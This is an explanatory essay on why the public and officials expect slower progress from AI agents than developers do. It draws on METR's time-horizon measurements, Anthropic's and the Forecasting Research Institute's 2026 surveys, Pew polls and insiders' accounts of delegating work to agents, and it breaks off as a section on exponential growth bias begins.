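# Why public and official expectations of AI agents lag behind those of AI developers

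## AI agents, their pace, and what it means to underestimate it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little human direction. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They now sell agents that write software, look up information and operate other programs. People who build these systems tend to expect them to improve very fast, while the public and many academics, business leaders and officials expect slower progress. The expectations gap is this difference in how fast groups expect AI capabilities to grow.

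A gap in expectations doesn't by itself show who is mistaken. The public and officials may underestimate the pace of progress, developers may overestimate it, or the two groups may mean different things by "progress".

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot takes in text and returns text. The Aalto University lesson *From Chatbots to Agents* gives the example of asking for the current time. A plain chatbot can only guess, because its training data cannot contain the answer, but an agent can check a clock. The agent's language model runs inside other software, called a scaffold, which uses tools to carry out the model's commands and returns the results to the model as text.

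METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has given both people and agents a task that involves writing a program to convert data files from one format to another. The agent gets the files and some examples of the same kind of data in the target format, and has to infer the conversion rules from the examples. Skilled programmers need about 56 minutes.

In a run, the model might start by planning to read the examples, guess the rules, write the program and check it. It then makes a tool call, which is a line of text that the scaffold treats as a command, and the scaffold opens the example files and returns their contents. The model writes a first program and has the scaffold run it. The program crashes because one record has no date. The scaffold returns the error message, and the model rewrites the faulty line and runs the program again. This time it finishes, but two fields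 come out in the wrong order. The model corrects the order and runs the program once more, and the output matches the examples.

A programmer using a chatbot could eventually get the same program, but she would repeatedly have to run it, read the error and paste it back into the chat, work that the agent does without her.

Correction is also where agents have tended to fail. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes them as struggling to string actions together more than they lack the skill for any single step. When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, went through samples of failed runs, they found that a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 had got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 cases out of 31. For o1, a later OpenAI model, it was 2 out of 32. (o1 had its own vice. It gave up too early in half of its failures,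 though on harder tasks.)

The word "agent" is often used more loosely than this. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) complained that every talk at an Anthropic developer conference used it dozens of times without defining it, until one speaker offered "models using tools in a loop". Willison later adopted much the same wording, adding that the loop serves a goal. The Decoder's *AI agents in 2025 will be all about managing inflated expectations* (2025) reports that Anthropic distinguishes agents, which choose their own next step, from workflows, in which a programmer has fixed the steps beforehand. By that standard, many products sold as agents in early 2025 were chatbots with a database attached. This matters for the expectations gap because people who tried one of those products and were unimpressed were not judging an agent in Anthropic's sense.

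### How METR measures pace

The most widely cited measure of agents' progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human.

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person seconds, such as picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and getting a program that tests trading strategies to run thirty times faster takes eight hours. The researchers paid professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and collected more than 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would.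 For 21 tasks they had no human timings and used their own estimates.

Next, each agent attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Success rates fall as tasks get longer. For each agent the researchers fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to success against the logarithm of task length, so that going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from one hour to two. The curve amounts to

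p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are the two numbers to fit. When t equals h, p is one half. So h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success drops off around it.

For OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, h was about 110 minutes. The 80% horizon, where the same curve crosses 80%, is four to six times shorter than h across models. If the ratio for o3 is five, its 80% horizon is 22 minutes, and the formula gives o3 a 64% chance of completing the 56-minute conversion task and about a 22% chance of completing an eight-hour task. An agent therefore fails at many tasks shorter than its horizon and completes some that are longer.

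Repeating this measurement for every leading model and plotting the horizons against release dates shows the pace of progress. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. From GPT-2 to o3, the horizon doubled about every 207 days, or seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at practically the same rate. From this, Toby Ord derived a rule of thumb in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents can do a task four times out of five about 14 months after they can do it half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with 228 tasks, found faster progress since 2023, with a doubling time of 131 days.

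Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four greatly changes a forecast. Suppose three forecasters agree that agents have a horizon of one hour today. One who expects it to double every seven months will predict about 35 hours in three years, and one who expects it to double every four months will predict 512. The third, who expects it to grow by an hour every seven months, will predict about six.

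The time horizon has serious limits, most of which METR has acknowledged. It measures task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works unattended for two hours; agents usually finish much sooner than people do. It is also based mostly on software tasks. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a screen and clicking.

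The tasks are also cleaner than real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and unwritten goals. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, although they improved at a similar rate on messy and clean ones. They also found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it, and that agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. A task that METR counts as eight hours might therefore take someone who knows the code between half an hour and an hour and a half.

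Estimates of any one model's time horizon are less certain than the trend across models. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) remodelled the uncertainty in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

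A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is a bigger advance at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) shows that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The paper does not dispute that the length of tasks AI can complete has grown exponentially.

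Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the trend largely does not carry over to ordinary work. He calculates that METR-style estimates at 80% success are 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI has measured on its own internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's. He extrapolated the METR-style figures from a different index of AI capability, so the exact multiples are unreliable. But he is probably right that the horizon is shorter on internal work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself finds its models weaker on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

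METR has responded by testing judgment as well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) includes a task in which models design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the designs useful but rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

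### Four questions that people run together

"AI is overrated" can be a claim about at least four things: capability (what agents can do now), pace (how fast that is changing), economic effect (how soon agents alter output, jobs and prices), and value (whether the change is good). Settling one of these questions does little to settle the others.

Even specialists who know what AI agents can currently do can underestimate how fast they are improving. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, knew that the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Some five weeks later, METR estimated the horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at around 12 hours. That increase was more than half of the doublings she had forecast for the whole year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concedes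 that her forecast already looked much too conservative, but warns that the new estimate was very noisy.

How fast agents improve can also differ from how fast they change the economy. The research group Epoch AI asks why, if AI can do many tasks that take an hour, billions of people still write their own emails, most of which take far less. Part of the answer is that people underuse the AI they have, though Epoch AI gives more weight to limits in the systems themselves. An unchanged office is therefore weak evidence that agents are improving slowly. A steep curve on METR's chart also gives little reason to expect the office to change next year. Even people in the industry expect a delay. The Decoder quotes Logan Kilpatrick, who ran Google's AI Studio, as saying that wide adoption usually comes about twelve months after a capability becomes possible.

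People most often confuse pace with value, or whether AI's effects will be good or bad. A copywriter might think AI will ruin her trade, cheapen public life and make a few companies too powerful, but also that an agent able to do a full day's programming reliably is more than ten years away. These views are consistent, and if such agents arrive in 2028, she will have underestimated AI's pace. Her combination of views is common. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a 2026 survey in which the public was gloomier than experts about AI's effects, and its median date for that milestone was years later than theirs. So a poll that finds widespread worry about AI doesn't show whether people expect it to move fast.

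To underestimate the pace is to expect a capability later than it arrives. Showing that someone has done this, and doesn't merely disagree with another forecaster, requires a checkable milestone and a date that has passed, or at least a trend strong enough to make the forecast look bad already.

### Who disagrees, and three accounts of why

Insiders are people who work at a frontier lab. Academic researchers study AI at universities. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate forecasts in forecasting tournaments, but need no special knowledge of AI. Business leaders decide whether their firms buy agents and reorganise around them. Officials (legislators, ministers, regulators, civil servants) decide what to regulate and what to prepare for. The public, in practice, means the people who answer general population surveys.

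The term "expert" is ambiguous because it covers anyone with professional knowledge of AI, whether or not they work in the industry. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, so an average across the panel combines the views of insiders with those of people who have no stake in a lab.

There are three competing explanations for why the public and officials expect less of AI agents than developers do. The first is that outsiders underestimate the technology's abilities and pace because they have seen free chatbots and old failures but never a capable agent at work. The second is that outsiders are right to discount hype, meaning claims that go beyond the evidence and bring in money, attention or influence, whether or not the speaker believes them. The third is that outsiders are right to expect capable agents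 to change the economy slowly, because firms, laws and habits take years to adjust to any new tool.

The explanations differ on who is wrong about the pace of AI agents. The public may underestimate it because they have seen too little of what agents can do, or insiders may be exaggerating it. If the economy changes slowly, both groups could be right, because insiders are talking about what agents can do and everyone else about what will happen to their jobs. More than one explanation can also be true at once. A lab's chief executive may exaggerate to an audience that has still seen too little, and both may be wrong about how long a hospital or a tax office takes to change.

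## What surveys show about who expects how much

Two surveys from 2026 measure the expectations gap fairly directly. In each, researchers asked the public and people who know the technology well the same questions about what AI would be able to do by specific dates. Anthropic compared American adults with its own staff, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the public with experts and superforecasters. In both surveys, the public expected slower progress, and the groups' answers were close for the present or near future but far apart for a few years out. Most other polls that people cite on the gap asked about something else, usually whether AI will be good or bad.

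### Anthropic's staff and American adults

In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for Anthropic, and Anthropic asked 1,334 of its own employees, from every department, mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. One set of questions asked when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at each of eight kinds of work, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Respondents had to judge only when this would be technically possible, not whether any employer would use it.

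The adults and staff surveyed gave similar answers about what AI can do now, but 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of adults.

Roughly two in five of the adults who gave an answer thought AI would match the best scientists within about four years, and Sacher and colleagues describe the public as expecting rapid progress and the staff as expecting even faster progress. We can't tell from the adults' figure how many years separate the two groups' expectations. It implies that the median adult expects such a discovery after 2030, but that could be 2032 or 2060.

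Anthropic also asked people what share of their own working hours AI could cover by 2030. The average answer was 28% among employed adults and 75% among its own staff, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park Jeong-hwan, 2026), a Korean-language summary of the study and its appendix. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers.

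These numbers probably overstate the disagreement about AI, because the two groups do different work. Much of the work at an AI company is programming, analysis and writing, whereas the American workforce includes many nurses, roofers and bus drivers. A roofer who answers 5% and an Anthropic engineer who answers 90% might agree about everything AI will be able to do in 2030. The Nobel question is better evidence because both groups were judging the same event, although people can differ on what would qualify. Someone who counts AlphaFold, the protein-structure program whose developers shared the 2024 chemistry prize, may think AI met the standard years ago.

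The groups also differ in how much time they say AI saves them today. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with it, compared with 59% of staff. The researchers fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model to calculate the US growth rate they implied. The median adult's answers implied that GDP would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%, though respondents did not forecast these rates themselves. According to Park, beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed more to the difference than any other factor in the model.

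Among both the public and Anthropic staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. The researchers infer that the groups have similar theories of the labour market but different experience of what AI can do. The data support the first inference, but experience is only one possible explanation for the difference in expectations, because the survey didn't test whether changing people's experience would change what they expect. People who already expected fast progress may also have been more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic.

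Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in the second half of September. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any item, while the implied growth rate rose only from 5.4% to 5.6%. With samples this large, sampling error alone would not usually produce a five-point rise in about five weeks. The rise might reflect a real shift in opinion or a difference in who happened to answer. The public's figure was still less than half the staff's.

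Morning Consult drew the adults in the study from an online panel of people who had signed up to take surveys. It weighted them to match the population by age, sex, race, education, region and income, but weighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured, as Sacher and colleagues acknowledge. The panel also leaves out adults who don't use the internet. I would be surprised if they expected faster progress than everyone else, so the true gap may be somewhat wider.

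People could also answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers excluded those answers. If the share for the Nobel question was in that range, the 39% is equivalent to 31% to 34% of everyone who was asked. Staff could not answer "don't know", though they could skip a question.

The staff all work for one company, and the study does not show whether people at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have answered the same way. Anthropic also sells the technology, polled its own employees and published the results. Two of the five authors are academic economists, Charles Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, though Korinek also sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council. These weaknesses are unlikely to account for a gap of 52 percentage points, but they are a good reason not to treat 91% as the view of the whole industry.

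### The LEAP panel

In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute asks the same people new questions about AI every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. They complain that public debate about AI is full of bold claims but has too few forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. Superforecasters and members of the public answer alongside the experts.

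The Forecasting Research Institute ran the eighth wave from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked how long METR's time horizon at 80% success would be at the end of 2026, when that horizon would reach eight hours, and whether AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be good or bad.

| LEAP wave 8 | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median forecast of the 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours |
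| Median year for an 80% horizon of eight hours | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |
| Share expecting a somewhat or very positive effect on the US | 69.8% | 57.5% | 42.0% |

The public, experts and superforecasters nearly agreed about the end of 2026. METR had already measured a time horizon of just over three hours before the survey wave closed. But the public's date for eight-hour tasks was seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters'.

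The public expected much slower progress than the experts or superforecasters did. Its median forecasts put the horizon at three hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours at the end of 2037. That is about 1.4 doublings in eleven years, or nearly eight years per doubling. The experts' medians imply a little over three years per doubling, and the superforecasters' about 20 months. METR's long-run trend is one doubling every seven months. At that rate, a three-hour horizon at the end of 2026 would reach eight hours before the end of 2027.

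The median answers of all three groups imply a marked slowdown, and the public's imply a near halt. I would not rely heavily on the exact doubling times, because the person who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

Most people in the public probably didn't check their two answers against each other, either. Forecasters also had good reasons to choose a later date than the trend suggests, such as the chance that progress stalls.

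The institute also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how large AI's impact would be by 2040. It used the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a level 7 technology, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between the public and the superforecasters doubled over those nine months.

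Wave 9, which the institute describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, shifted to catastrophes, cybercrime, democratic backsliding and government restrictions on AI models, so it is less relevant to how fast agents will improve.

### Experts and the heads of the labs

Experts expect more of AI than the public does, but much less than the leaders of frontier labs do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) lists this among the main findings of the first three survey waves. Leaders of AI companies have talked of a near future in which AI cures all diseases and replaces whole classes of jobs. LEAP's experts think it will take decades to reach even artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work.

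In wave 8 the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It had to do so on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

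The dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which the typical expert thought was 80% likely. The typical expert was therefore giving AGI roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of arriving by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039.

The institute found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. This suggests that working in the AI industry isn't by itself associated with expecting very fast progress, and that the sharpest divide is between the leaders of a few labs and almost everyone else. But if the panel splits evenly, each profession has only about 85 people, too few to reveal a modest difference. "Industry" also includes people at companies that have never trained a frontier model, so the average could hide a small group of insiders who expect very fast progress.

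When the institute launched LEAP in November 2025, superforecasters and experts mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. By the following spring, the superforecasters' median dates for eight-hour tasks and for AGI were earlier than the experts'.

### The disputed scenario question

One of LEAP's early questions drew criticism that led the institute to correct its report. The question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, produce a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and plan and book a family holiday. Some homes have robots that can unload a dishwasher. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute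 asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average prediction was 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves about half for moderate.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), objected that even the slow scenario was extremely aggressive, and that panelists had no way to say that AI would barely improve. Respondents who see so much progress labelled "slow" may take it as the minimum and raise their other expectations, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

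The critic later also complained that the institute had presented the 23% as the chance of rapid progress, although the panelists had forecast a share of votes. The two can be very different. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might be 90% sure that she will win the election.

One of the LEAP report's authors replied, speaking personally, that anyone who expected stagnation could still choose "slow" as the best match. The author added that other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes and that some panelists had thought the slow scenario had already come true. By early December 2025 the institute had reworded its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, and it made the same change to its launch post.

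The critic was right about the reporting, and the institute in effect conceded this. Rewording the results can't undo any anchoring, however, and only a second version of the question with a lower bottom option could measure it. The critic's claim that the slow scenario was extreme has held up less well, at least for software. About three months after the post appeared, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks half the time, though these tasks were much tidier than freelance work. The claim is stronger for robots, because forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did not expect comparable household robots until mid-2032.

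None of this affects the dates for eight-hour tasks, because the institute asked about a published benchmark for those and offered no scenarios to choose from.

### How wording moves the dates

Small changes in a question's wording can move AGI forecasts by more than the gap between the public and the experts. The same forum exchange cites a survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, in which the median date differed by 69 years depending on whether the question concerned "tasks" or "occupations". Occupations consist of tasks, so an AI that can do every task would seem able to do every occupation, and the two dates ought to be close. The LEAP author who replied to the critic thought this equivalence was open to dispute. Even so, people seem to picture different things when they read the two words, perhaps a list of separate chores for "tasks" and a surgeon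 or a head teacher with all her responsibilities for "occupations".

The answer format also affects estimates. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. The LEAP author argued, reasonably, that this gap reflects the difficulty of expressing very small probabilities more than the effect of wording in general, so it is a poor guide to how much wording might change a forecast of AGI.

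Wording could therefore make the public appear to expect AGI earlier than experts do. Suppose a pollster asks the public when AI will be "as intelligent as a person". Someone who has had a fluent conversation with a chatbot may well answer that it already is. An expert who answers LEAP's question has to imagine one system beating nine out of ten professionals in every desk job, at a limited cost, and says 2050. The public would then seem to expect AGI more than 20 years earlier than experts, even if both respondents agreed about what every existing AI system can do.

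For this reason, comparisons within one survey are much more reliable than comparisons between surveys. Even within one survey, though, the same words can mean different things to different groups. A programmer has a fair idea of what an eight-hour software task involves, but a florist has to guess, so the public's estimate of 2037 may partly reflect how difficult such a task sounds.

The apparent gap can also depend on the time span of the question. In LEAP, the public and the experts gave similar forecasts for the end of 2026, but their dates for eight-hour tasks were seven years apart.

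### Why optimism is a poor measure of pace

The best-known comparison of experts and the public, by the nonpartisan polling organisation Pew Research Center, measures optimism. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts between August and October 2024. Pew recruited the adults by randomly sampling home addresses, which gives nearly everyone a chance of selection and is sounder than Anthropic's opt-in panel. The experts were US residents who had written papers for, or presented at, any of 21 AI-related conferences.

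Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Similarly, 76% of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Pew's Eileen Yam discussed these results in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in September 2025. The published summary of the interview describes the gap between public perception and the optimism of AI insiders as "night and day".

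None of those questions asks how soon anything will happen, and a gloomy answer is compatible with expecting either fast or slow progress.

Pew's questions about jobs come closer to measuring how much people think AI will do, and on these the public often expects more than experts do. 64% of the public thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. The difference varies by occupation. About three-quarters of both groups expected fewer jobs for cashiers, but 62% of experts and only 33% of the public expected fewer for truck drivers. These forecasts are also an imperfect measure of how capable people expect AI to be, since an expert may expect AI to do much existing work and new jobs to replace those lost.

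In Pew's survey, six in ten experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. LEAP's forecasts showed no such systematic split between professions. Academics may distrust AI companies more than industry staff do and still expect AI to improve about as fast.

In LEAP's wave 8, the superforecasters were the most optimistic group and expected the fastest AI progress, while the public was the least optimistic and expected the slowest. Optimism and expected pace don't match in other surveys. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 US adults by Axios and the polling company CivicScience. Overall sentiment about AI scored 42 out of 100, more negative than positive, yet respondents expected AI to make the economy grow.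 They did not expect it to create jobs.

Even very large polls can omit how fast people expect AI to advance. In late 2025, Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI; 48% ranked curing diseases among their top three hopes, and 64% feared job losses (Anthropic, 2026).

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a slight majority of Americans polled in March 2026 thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. This suggests that about half of the public had underestimated AI, although people remember their old expectations badly and few will have written them down. People who say that AI has surprised them may since have raised their forecasts a lot, a little or not at all.

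## The case that outsiders see too little of the technology

If outsiders have seen too little of what agents can do, their slow forecasts may be a sensible inference from poor evidence.

Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company, put this case to a very wide audience in *Something big is happening in AI* (2026). He compared the start of 2026 with February 2020, when a few people were worrying about a virus overseas and most others thought they were overreacting. He wrote that he could describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to a finished product, which the agent had opened, clicked through and corrected on its own. He said that people who tried ChatGPT in 2023 or early 2024 and were unimpressed had been right, but that the models had since changed beyond recognition.

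*My agents are working. Are yours?* (Clark, 2026) describes how Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set several research agents to work before a dawn hike. By the time he had phone reception again, they had written reports on solar panel prices, the fight over seatbelts and the progress of AI. He thought each report would have taken him about a week, and he is a fair judge because he summarises research papers every week for a newsletter. Another agent took less than an hour to build a search tool for his newsletter archive, which he had been starting and dropping with earlier models for several years.

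These are anecdotes from people with money in the industry, and neither man gives a failure rate. But even Chilson and Frazier (2026), who called Shumer's tone and conclusions irresponsible in their reply, *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI can complete long, complex tasks at record speed.

In his speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) predicted that AI would go further than almost anyone outside his conference audience expected. But he also said that people generally know what is going on, and that AI companies should do less persuading and more listening. He was referring to the public's fears rather than its expectations of how fast AI will improve.

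The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, makes a similar case to European policymakers. In *Beyond the AI hype*, a set of answers to sceptical questions, CFG concedes that chatbots miscount letters and invent facts, which makes large claims about AI hard to believe. In a longer report of the same title, it argues that forecasters should look at what AI does best rather than what it does worst, because people can choose to use it where it is strongest. This argument is more persuasive for a program that only has to predict the shape of a protein than for an agent, which may have to read a web page, do a sum and fill in a form within one job, and can fail at whichever it does worst.

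CFG's evidence stops in early 2025, and some of it is now in doubt. CFG cites a study reporting that scientists using AI discovered 44% more materials. MIT, where the study's author had been a student, said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

### The labs' head start

Staff at frontier labs use models before anyone else can. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the lead at weeks for finished models and months for early data from models still in training. The lead can be longer, as it was with Anthropic's Mythos model. *AI #162*, by the blogger thezvi, reported that a leak in the spring of 2026 had revealed the model, which was larger than Anthropic's Opus models and which the company believed to be a step change in cyber capabilities. Anthropic gave selected organisations access in April and, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos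 5*, launched a model of the same class for general use in June.

At METR's recent rate of one doubling every 131 days, a two-month lead means a time horizon about 1.4 times as long, and a six-month lead means one about 2.6 times as long. This gives insiders a somewhat better view of the present, but a fixed delay should shift a forecast only by the length of the delay. Someone who sees every model six months late should expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks six months later than an insider does. The public respondents in LEAP expected this nine years later than the superforecasters did, even though superforecasters as a group have no early access to models.

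### Chatting and delegating

A larger difference is in what people do with the models they have. OpenAI sells an agent called Codex, first for programming and now for office work too, alongside ChatGPT. Researchers from OpenAI, Columbia, Duke and the University of Pennsylvania compared how much three groups used each product, a study covered in Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). Vaughan (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, gives these figures for June 2026:

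| Group | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual users | Under 1% in 28 days | 16.5% |
| Users in organisations | 17.3% in 28 days | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Nearly all, every week | 99.8% |

Fewer than 1% of individual users had used the agent, but they accounted for about a sixth of the text that the two products generated for individuals, measured in output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes).

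The token shares overstate how far OpenAI's staff have switched from chatting to agents, because an agent that works for an hour writes far more than a chatbot answering a question. The table also covers only one company's agent, so someone who chats with ChatGPT and programs with Anthropic's Claude Code is counted as not using an agent. Neither problem comes close to explaining a gap between under 1% and nearly everyone.

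Even inside OpenAI, working with agents is new. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the average engineer there switched to Codex in December 2025, and legal, finance and recruiting staff switched around April 2026. By June, the heaviest 1% of daily users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day by using many agents at once.

AI use outside OpenAI is becoming more unequal. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* finds that firms in the top tenth by AI use generated 2.6 times as many output tokens per user as typical firms in January 2026, and 8.3 times as many later in the year. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* finds that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much of the models' reasoning as a typical user. Because OpenAI earns more when people use its products heavily, there is reason to distrust its advice about how much AI they need, but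 less reason to distrust its usage counts.

In *Silent Sirens, Flashing For Us All*, an essay from the end of 2025, Clark argues that more people don't delegate to AI agents because it takes free time, curiosity, money for a good model and the ability to turn an idea into a task. While his children slept, he got an agent to build a working simulation of predators and prey in about five minutes. He thinks most people never see AI do this because they ask it questions such as how to keep a turkey moist. He predicted that by the summer of 2026 many people who worked with the best systems would feel they lived in "a parallel world".

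Sometimes a capable model fails because it lacks access to what it needs. The Learning Agency's *The Gap Between AI's Advanced Capabilities And Everyday Use* (2026) gives the example of collecting lesson materials from museum and library websites, many of which block automated visitors. A teacher who tries this sees an incompetent chatbot, though the same model might have succeeded with an official connection to the sites.

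The usage figures show that most people have little experience of agents, but they don't show that experience would change anyone's forecast, since people who already expect a lot from agents are more likely to try them.

### Old models and free ones

Shumer also blames free products, which he says are more than a year behind the paid ones. At METR's recent rate, time horizons double 2.8 times a year, so a person using a year-old model would be judging AI by a system with about a seventh of the current time horizon.

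Shumer gives no evidence for the one-year figure, but at least one case was worse. Willison (2026) found in April that ChatGPT's voice mode, when asked, gave April 2024 as the end of its training data. He concluded that it ran on a much older and weaker model than the text version. He thought many users would assume the opposite, since the AI they can talk to seems like it should be the smartest.

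Nobody knows how many sceptics still judge AI by a chatbot they tried in 2023. Shumer says this is common, but his only evidence is the people he knows. If outdated impressions were the main cause of the gap, the public should have disagreed with Anthropic's staff and LEAP's experts about the present as well as the future, but it mostly agreed with them about the present.

### Gains that few people can judge

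The strongest reactions to agents come from programmers. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Anthropic, told a podcast that he had been in a "state of AI psychosis" since December, trying to find out what was possible, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). (Other heavy users told Axios that supervising several agents at once was exhausting.)

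The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports Karpathy's explanation for why others don't share his astonishment. AI has improved most in fields where a computer can check the answer. A lab can have a model attempt a programming problem many times, run tests on each attempt, and adjust the model to make the kinds of attempt that passed more likely. Nobody can write such a test for a wedding speech. Karpathy adds that labs put more people on programming because business customers pay more for it than for chat.

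A copywriter who says AI has barely improved this year may therefore be right about copywriting. She would be wrong only if she assumed agents were improving as slowly at everything. A programmer can make the opposite mistake, and METR's much shorter time horizons for work that involves looking at a screen and clicking suggest that some do.

Most people also can't tell good code from bad. Insiders are impressed when an agent reorganises 50,000 lines of code well, but most outsiders can see only that the program runs.

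LEAP's computer scientists don't seem to expect faster progress than its economists, which suggests that familiarity with code doesn't explain much of the gap. But a computer scientist may never have delegated anything to an agent.

### Exponential growth bias

People who know exactly what agents can do today may still misjudge what agents will be able to do in three years. One possible reason is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage.

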